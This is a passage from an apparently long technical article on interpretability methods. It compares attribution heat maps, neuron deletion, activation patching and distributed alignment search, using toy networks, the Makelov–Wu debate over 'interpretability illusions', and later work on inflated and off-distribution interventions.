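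Other researchers keep ordinary maps but compare many of them statistically. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for regions whose importance across a dataset correlates with a sensitive attribute such as sex, which may not be visible to a person in a medical scan. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes maps that show which parts of the training pictures influenced an answer. The experimenters planted a patch in varying proportions of one class's pictures, and as the patch became more common, more of the map's importance fell inside it. This graded response is better evidence than a single bright spot on a map. But the planted patch had its own location, so neither approach shows that a map can separate two features that always overlap.

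### Features that share a neuron

Concept-level credit depends on different concepts using different channels. If a single channel responded equally to red and to discs, the example pictures for both concepts would identify that channel, and each concept would receive all of its credit. Many trained networks seem to have mixed neurons like this.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) uses heat maps to examine neurons in a classifier of skin lesions. In the classifier's training data, 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones appeared with a coloured patch. Some neurons near the output were active on the patch and others on the lesion. A third group was active on the lesion when it appeared alone, but on the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer set about 96% of its weights to zero,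 but kept some of these mixed neurons. The heat maps cover only a few neurons, and they show where those neurons were active but not what they responded to there.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) describe a neuron whose heat map could mislead because it covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. When they altered the picture to increase the neuron's activation, the wires became stronger but the cougar did not. This technique can separate features that a heat map merges, although they note that it may not work for features with no visible location, such as a person's sex.

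Deleting a mixed neuron removes everything it carries. Suppose two neurons compute h₁ = S + W and h₂ = S − W, and the output is ½(h₁ + h₂) = S, so adding the watermark never changes the output. The table shows what happens on a dog image with the watermark, where S and W are both 1.

| Intervention on a marked dog | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
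| Copy h₁ from the unmarked picture | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Copy both from the unmarked picture | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On an unmarked dog, deleting h₁ lowers the output only from 1 to ½. An experimenter who saw the output drop twice as much on marked pictures might call h₁ the watermark neuron, though the same deletion also removes half the evidence for a dog. Copying both neurons changes only the difference h₁ − h₂, which is 2W, and doesn't change the output. Under the removal account, whether this network uses the watermark therefore depends on whether we test single neurons or directions.

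Deleting a whole position has the same defect. If we set both c and s to 0 at the red disc, the outputs of all four classifiers in the first table drop from 1 to 0. Setting c alone to 0 changes the output only for the classifier that uses colour and the one that requires both features.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, found signs of this problem when they tried to stop a lesion classifier from using the patch. They scored each neuron by the average share of its highlighted region that fell inside the patch. In a ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 37% to only 40%. Many of the other neurons had middling scores, and their highlighted regions shifted between the patch and the lesion from picture to picture.

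They then searched the whole network for connections it didn't need when benign lesions with patches were left out of the data. Removing these connections nearly closed the accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without patches, but partly because accuracy on those without patches fell from 57% to 49%. They conclude that the removed connections had carried information about both the patch and malignancy. This is plausible, but the experiment also changed the mix of benign and malignant pictures used to select the connections, which could have made the network more or less likely to answer "malignant" overall. Removing the same number of random connections would have been a useful comparison.

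Features may be even more mixed in vision transformers. The average neuron score was 0.23 in one transformer and 0.40 in ResNet-18, with few neurons devoted to the patch. Some attention heads linked lesion areas to patch areas. Attention also moves information between positions. In Huang and Chang's counting experiment, one square's token carried a rough count of the other objects, so deleting it removed information about more than that square. A highlighted position in a transformer's later layers may therefore reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

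### Settling a disputed case

A heat map is most useful for choosing a region to test. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution this way. It first groups the regions where shortcuts seem to contribute, then intervenes on them inside a fixed network to see whether performance changes. If replacing a region's contents never changes the score, none of the features in it affects the output on those pictures, unless another region can compensate. If the score does change, the test has not yet shown which feature in the region is responsible.

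Suppose the owner of the watermark classifier retrains it, and the map still highlights the top of the picture. One colleague argues that the classifier still uses the watermark, and another that the map highlights any bright patch. The mark both brightens its area and adds sharp edges, so the owner can cross these two features in the same place. A blurred mark adds brightness with hardly any edges, and an outline that is half lighter and half darker than its surroundings adds edges without changing the average brightness. The results might look like this:

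| Added to the same unmarked picture | Dog score before retraining | Dog score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brightness only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Edges only | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Full watermark | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Here the retrained classifier has stopped responding to the edges but responds to the brightness as much as before. The heat map could highlight the same area for both versions of the classifier, and neither colleague would be entirely right. The owner should repeat the test on many dogs and cats, and on a control network trained without watermarks. If the control's scores also rise by 0.10 when the patch is brighter, the remaining response is not evidence of the old shortcut.

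Some features, such as a lesion's texture and its irregular border, are too closely bound together to edit separately in a picture. In that case, the owner can try the same four combinations inside the network by patching one direction for each feature. The accuracy of the result depends on how well those directions represent the features, and if the two point nearly the same way, changing one will also change the other.

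## Whether an intervention reveals use or creates it

An intervention can make a network appear to use a feature that it doesn't normally use. Suppose the owner patches a direction that seems to represent the watermark, and the dog score rises. This doesn't establish that the classifier normally uses the watermark, because the patch may have put the network into a state that no picture produces and raised the score through a route that carries no signal in a normal run. Backup components can cause the opposite error, where an intervention fails to reveal a feature that the network does use.

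### A patch that activates a dormant unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Unit 1 carries the input but is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is 0. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if something else activated it. Unit 3 produces the network's output.

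Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes only the part of the activations that lies along v. If h comes from the original run and h′ from the other run, then

patched h = h + [v·(h′ − h)]v

Let the original input be 1 and the other input 5, so h′ − h is (4, 0, 4). The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Patching along v adds (2, 2, 0) to h, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5.

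| What we patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Units 1 and 2 have no effect when we patch them separately. When we patch along their sum, the difference in unit 1 also changes unit 2, setting it to 2 even though it is 0 on every real input. Someone who looked only at the output would think this direction explains it as well as unit 3 does.

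### How a direction can outdo its layer

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They looked for the signal that encodes which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer. They searched two places in layer 8. One was the MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

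Each patch was assessed by the share of the right name's margin over the wrong name that it removed, and by how often the model then gave the wrong name. A negative share means the patch increased the margin.

| What they patched | Margin removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
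| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in it have no effect on later computation. In the residual stream, a direction is "connected" if the name mover heads can read it.

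Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole layer that contains it, because patching the whole layer also changes everything else in the layer, and those changes can have the opposite effect. If the effects add, which is roughly true for small changes, the rest of the MLP must have contributed about −55 points.

We can reproduce this by giving Muted a dormant neuron c, which is 0 on every picture and has an outgoing weight of 2. The output is then S + 2c. Between an unmarked picture and its marked copy, (a, c) changes by (1, 0), which we can split into two perpendicular parts:

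(1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)

Adding only (½, ½) raises the output by 1, and adding only (½, −½) lowers it by 1. Patching the whole layer adds both, so the output stays the same. Patching only along the sum of a and c therefore raises the dog score by 1, even though the network's answers never depend on the watermark.

Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This worked even better than the direction in the real MLP. This result is their strongest evidence, because random weights can't contain a mechanism the model learned for this task. They expect such directions in nearly every MLP between two components that pass a feature through the residual stream.

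### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are common but object to calling them illusions. Real inputs make activations vary in disconnected directions as well as connected ones, so even a good direction usually has a disconnected part. They would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

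Wu and colleagues argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would reject even unit 3. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with only this part in the example above, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the effect.

This calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss even larger, but with length 1, which the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and there is no loss. Their broader doubt about the test still holds, because the connected part of the misleading direction also points along (0, 2, 1). After rescaling, it gives 5 too, so the test gives the same result for both directions. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where there are 768 connected directions instead of one.

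The two groups also disagree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues say a direction that switches 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They point out that the margin can fall by half when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes nothing in practice. That warning is fair, but GPT-2's average margin here was about 3.3, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads share this signal, so we shouldn't expect patching one component to switch many answers.

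In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that changed a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger here, because a direction trained on one pair of facts may just insert the desired answer, and nobody had tested these directions on other facts.

The hardest part of the dispute is that the same network can be described in different coordinates. In the network whose output is S + a − b, we can describe the two neurons, a and b, by their sum and difference. The sum carries the watermark but has no effect on the output, while the difference would affect the output if it varied but is always 0. A cancelling pair is therefore a disconnected direction and a dormant one, described in different coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for their three-unit network, but argue that in a real model the change of coordinates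 would mix components that do different jobs, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

This matters for the removal account, under which S + a − b counts as using the watermark. If the account also accepts arbitrary directions, then Muted, with its dormant neuron, must count as using the watermark too. Given the result with random weights, almost any network that encodes a feature might then count as using that feature. The account is more plausible if it is limited to components that someone could separately delete or retrain.

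### How training inflates an effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask how much of a learned direction's effect comes from the network and how much from the way researchers trained the direction. They compare the effect with that of whole-state patching, which copies all the activations at the same place from the other run. Patching involves no training, so it can't create an effect by optimising for one. They call a learned direction's effect inflated if it is larger than the effect of patching.

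The geometry explains why this happens. Let Δ be the difference in activations between the two runs, and w the gradient of the output. For small changes,

whole-state effect = w·Δ

effect along v = (w·v)(v·Δ)

The second quantity is largest when v lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between them is θ, that direction's effect exceeds the whole-state effect by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In the three-unit network, θ is about 72° and the factor is 2.1. The best direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, well above the 5 that the other input produces. Training that keeps rewarding a larger change will tend to find such a direction.

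Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state must reproduce the other run's output exactly. When they trained DAS with cross-entropy, the usual objective, its effect exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median DAS effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When they changed only the objective, to target the correct effect, the median distance from that effect was 3%. This is good evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective.

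They also compared the two kinds of patch inside the six smallest models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the answer although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they patched one other region as well. Most of these DAS effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

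Even where whole-state patching had some effect, DAS could also have a much larger one. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the full effect, while patching only the direction DAS had learned moved it by 86%. When the experimenters held all later attention patterns at their original values, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%, so it had mostly worked by making later heads attend more to that word.

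Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other region, and use the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

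They also advise repeating the patch with attention frozen.

This comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction passes because patching it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), although other evidence supports that direction. Whole-state patching also can't distinguish a dormant route from two active routes that cancel each other out.

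### Activations outside the natural range

We can also look for false positives by checking whether the patched activations resemble any that real inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that they often don't. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate comes from a natural activation. The paper reports departures from natural activations with three common methods, including DAS.

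A departure can be harmless. An unusual value along a direction makes no difference to the answer if later layers ignore that direction, or if they use only the value's sign and the patch preserves it. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the answer may still affect an intermediate layer that someone wants to explain.

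They call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. In their example, the natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. A later neuron computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is 0 for all four. To turn B into A, an experimenter might add the difference between the class averages, (½, ½, 0, −½). The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (½, ½, 1, −½), and the neuron's value becomes ½. The network now answers "A", but only because of a neuron that is silent on every real example of A.

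A test that covers only one context could also miss the damage. In a version of this network extended with a context signal, the same patch produced "A" in some contexts and a third class in others.

Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to DAS when an intervention moves activations away from natural ones that have the intended property. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this departure without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, they trained the direction on a version of the penalty alone. One measure of the departure was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual objective, and accuracy was just as high. They warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the departure is smaller. The same caution applies to the dose experiments on backup components, and even more to the amplification in restoration tests.

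*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, flags patched activations that lie far from the normal ones. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. This rule can't identify which pathway produced the effect, because a large effect might come from either a natural pathway or a hidden one.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a patched activation's distance from natural activations shows which pathway the patch works through. They planted pathways in four language models, choosing ones that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then switched these pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation identified these patches with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. This is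 worse than chance (0.5), so the patches that worked through the planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

The paper's own test limits each MLP neuron downstream of the patch to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This identified the wrong route with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also accounted for combinations did better in some cases, but not reliably.

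Training made the problem worse. On the same task, when the planted pathways showed up in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mostly on them. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural later activations reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%. These figures describe DAS's behavior when a convenient hidden pathway exists and don't measure how often one does.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of a hidden pathway in at most 0.8% of successful patches. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only when they barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the natural signal. The low figures are compatible with the thousands of suspicious places that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because those effects ran largely through attention, which a limit on MLP neurons may not catch.

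### A successful patch after retraining

Suppose the watermark classifier originally computes S + a + 2c, where a copies the mark and c is always 0. Retraining sets the weight on a to 0, which leaves S + 2c. The table shows how much the output rises when we add the mark to a picture, or when we patch activations from the marked copy into the unmarked one.

| Output | Add the mark | Patch the whole layer | Patch neuron a | Patch the strongest direction |
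|---|---|---|---|---|
| S + a + 2c (before) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.62 |
| S + 2c (after) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S + a − b (another possible result) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An owner who trained a new direction after each version and compared only the last column would see the effect fall by 38%. The classifier would still seem to rely heavily on the watermark, although the watermark no longer changes any answer. The remaining effect shows that a dormant route exists, but it isn't evidence that the classifier uses the watermark now. The route may still matter to someone who plans more training, which could make it active.

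The last row needs different treatment because neuron a is a real component that someone could delete. An owner who plans to prune the network should therefore patch single neurons too.

### Controls that both sides could accept

Both groups accept one positive result, the direction in GPT-2's residual stream. Makelov and colleagues trained it on some sentences and tested it on others with new names, objects, places and wording. Intervening on it switched most answers, and removing its disconnected part made little difference. It also resembled a direction they had found without DAS, by calculating which direction would most shift the name mover heads' attention (cosine similarity 0.78, where 1 means identical). Wu and colleagues repeated the search and matched the intended answer 70% of the time in the residual stream, compared with 4% in the MLP.

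The patch's location also helps explain why this case is less controversial. Every earlier block that affects the final word's position adds its output to the residual stream there, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in such bottlenecks.

For the watermark, the owner should choose a layer that nothing bypasses and first copy all of its activations between marked and unmarked versions of the same picture. If this changes the dog score, the owner can look for a responsible direction by training one to match that change rather than to produce the largest change. That direction should also work on new pictures of both animals. Its effect should remain when the owner removes its disconnected part and keeps later neurons within their natural ranges and, in a transformer, when the owner freezes attention.

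*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, adds that ablation should destroy the behaviour that patching restores. That result is useful supporting evidence, but requiring it is too strict, because deleting one copy in Duplicate changes nothing.

The owner should also run the same search on a network trained without watermarks. If the search finds an equally strong direction there, the result on the retrained classifier is not evidence that the old shortcut survived.
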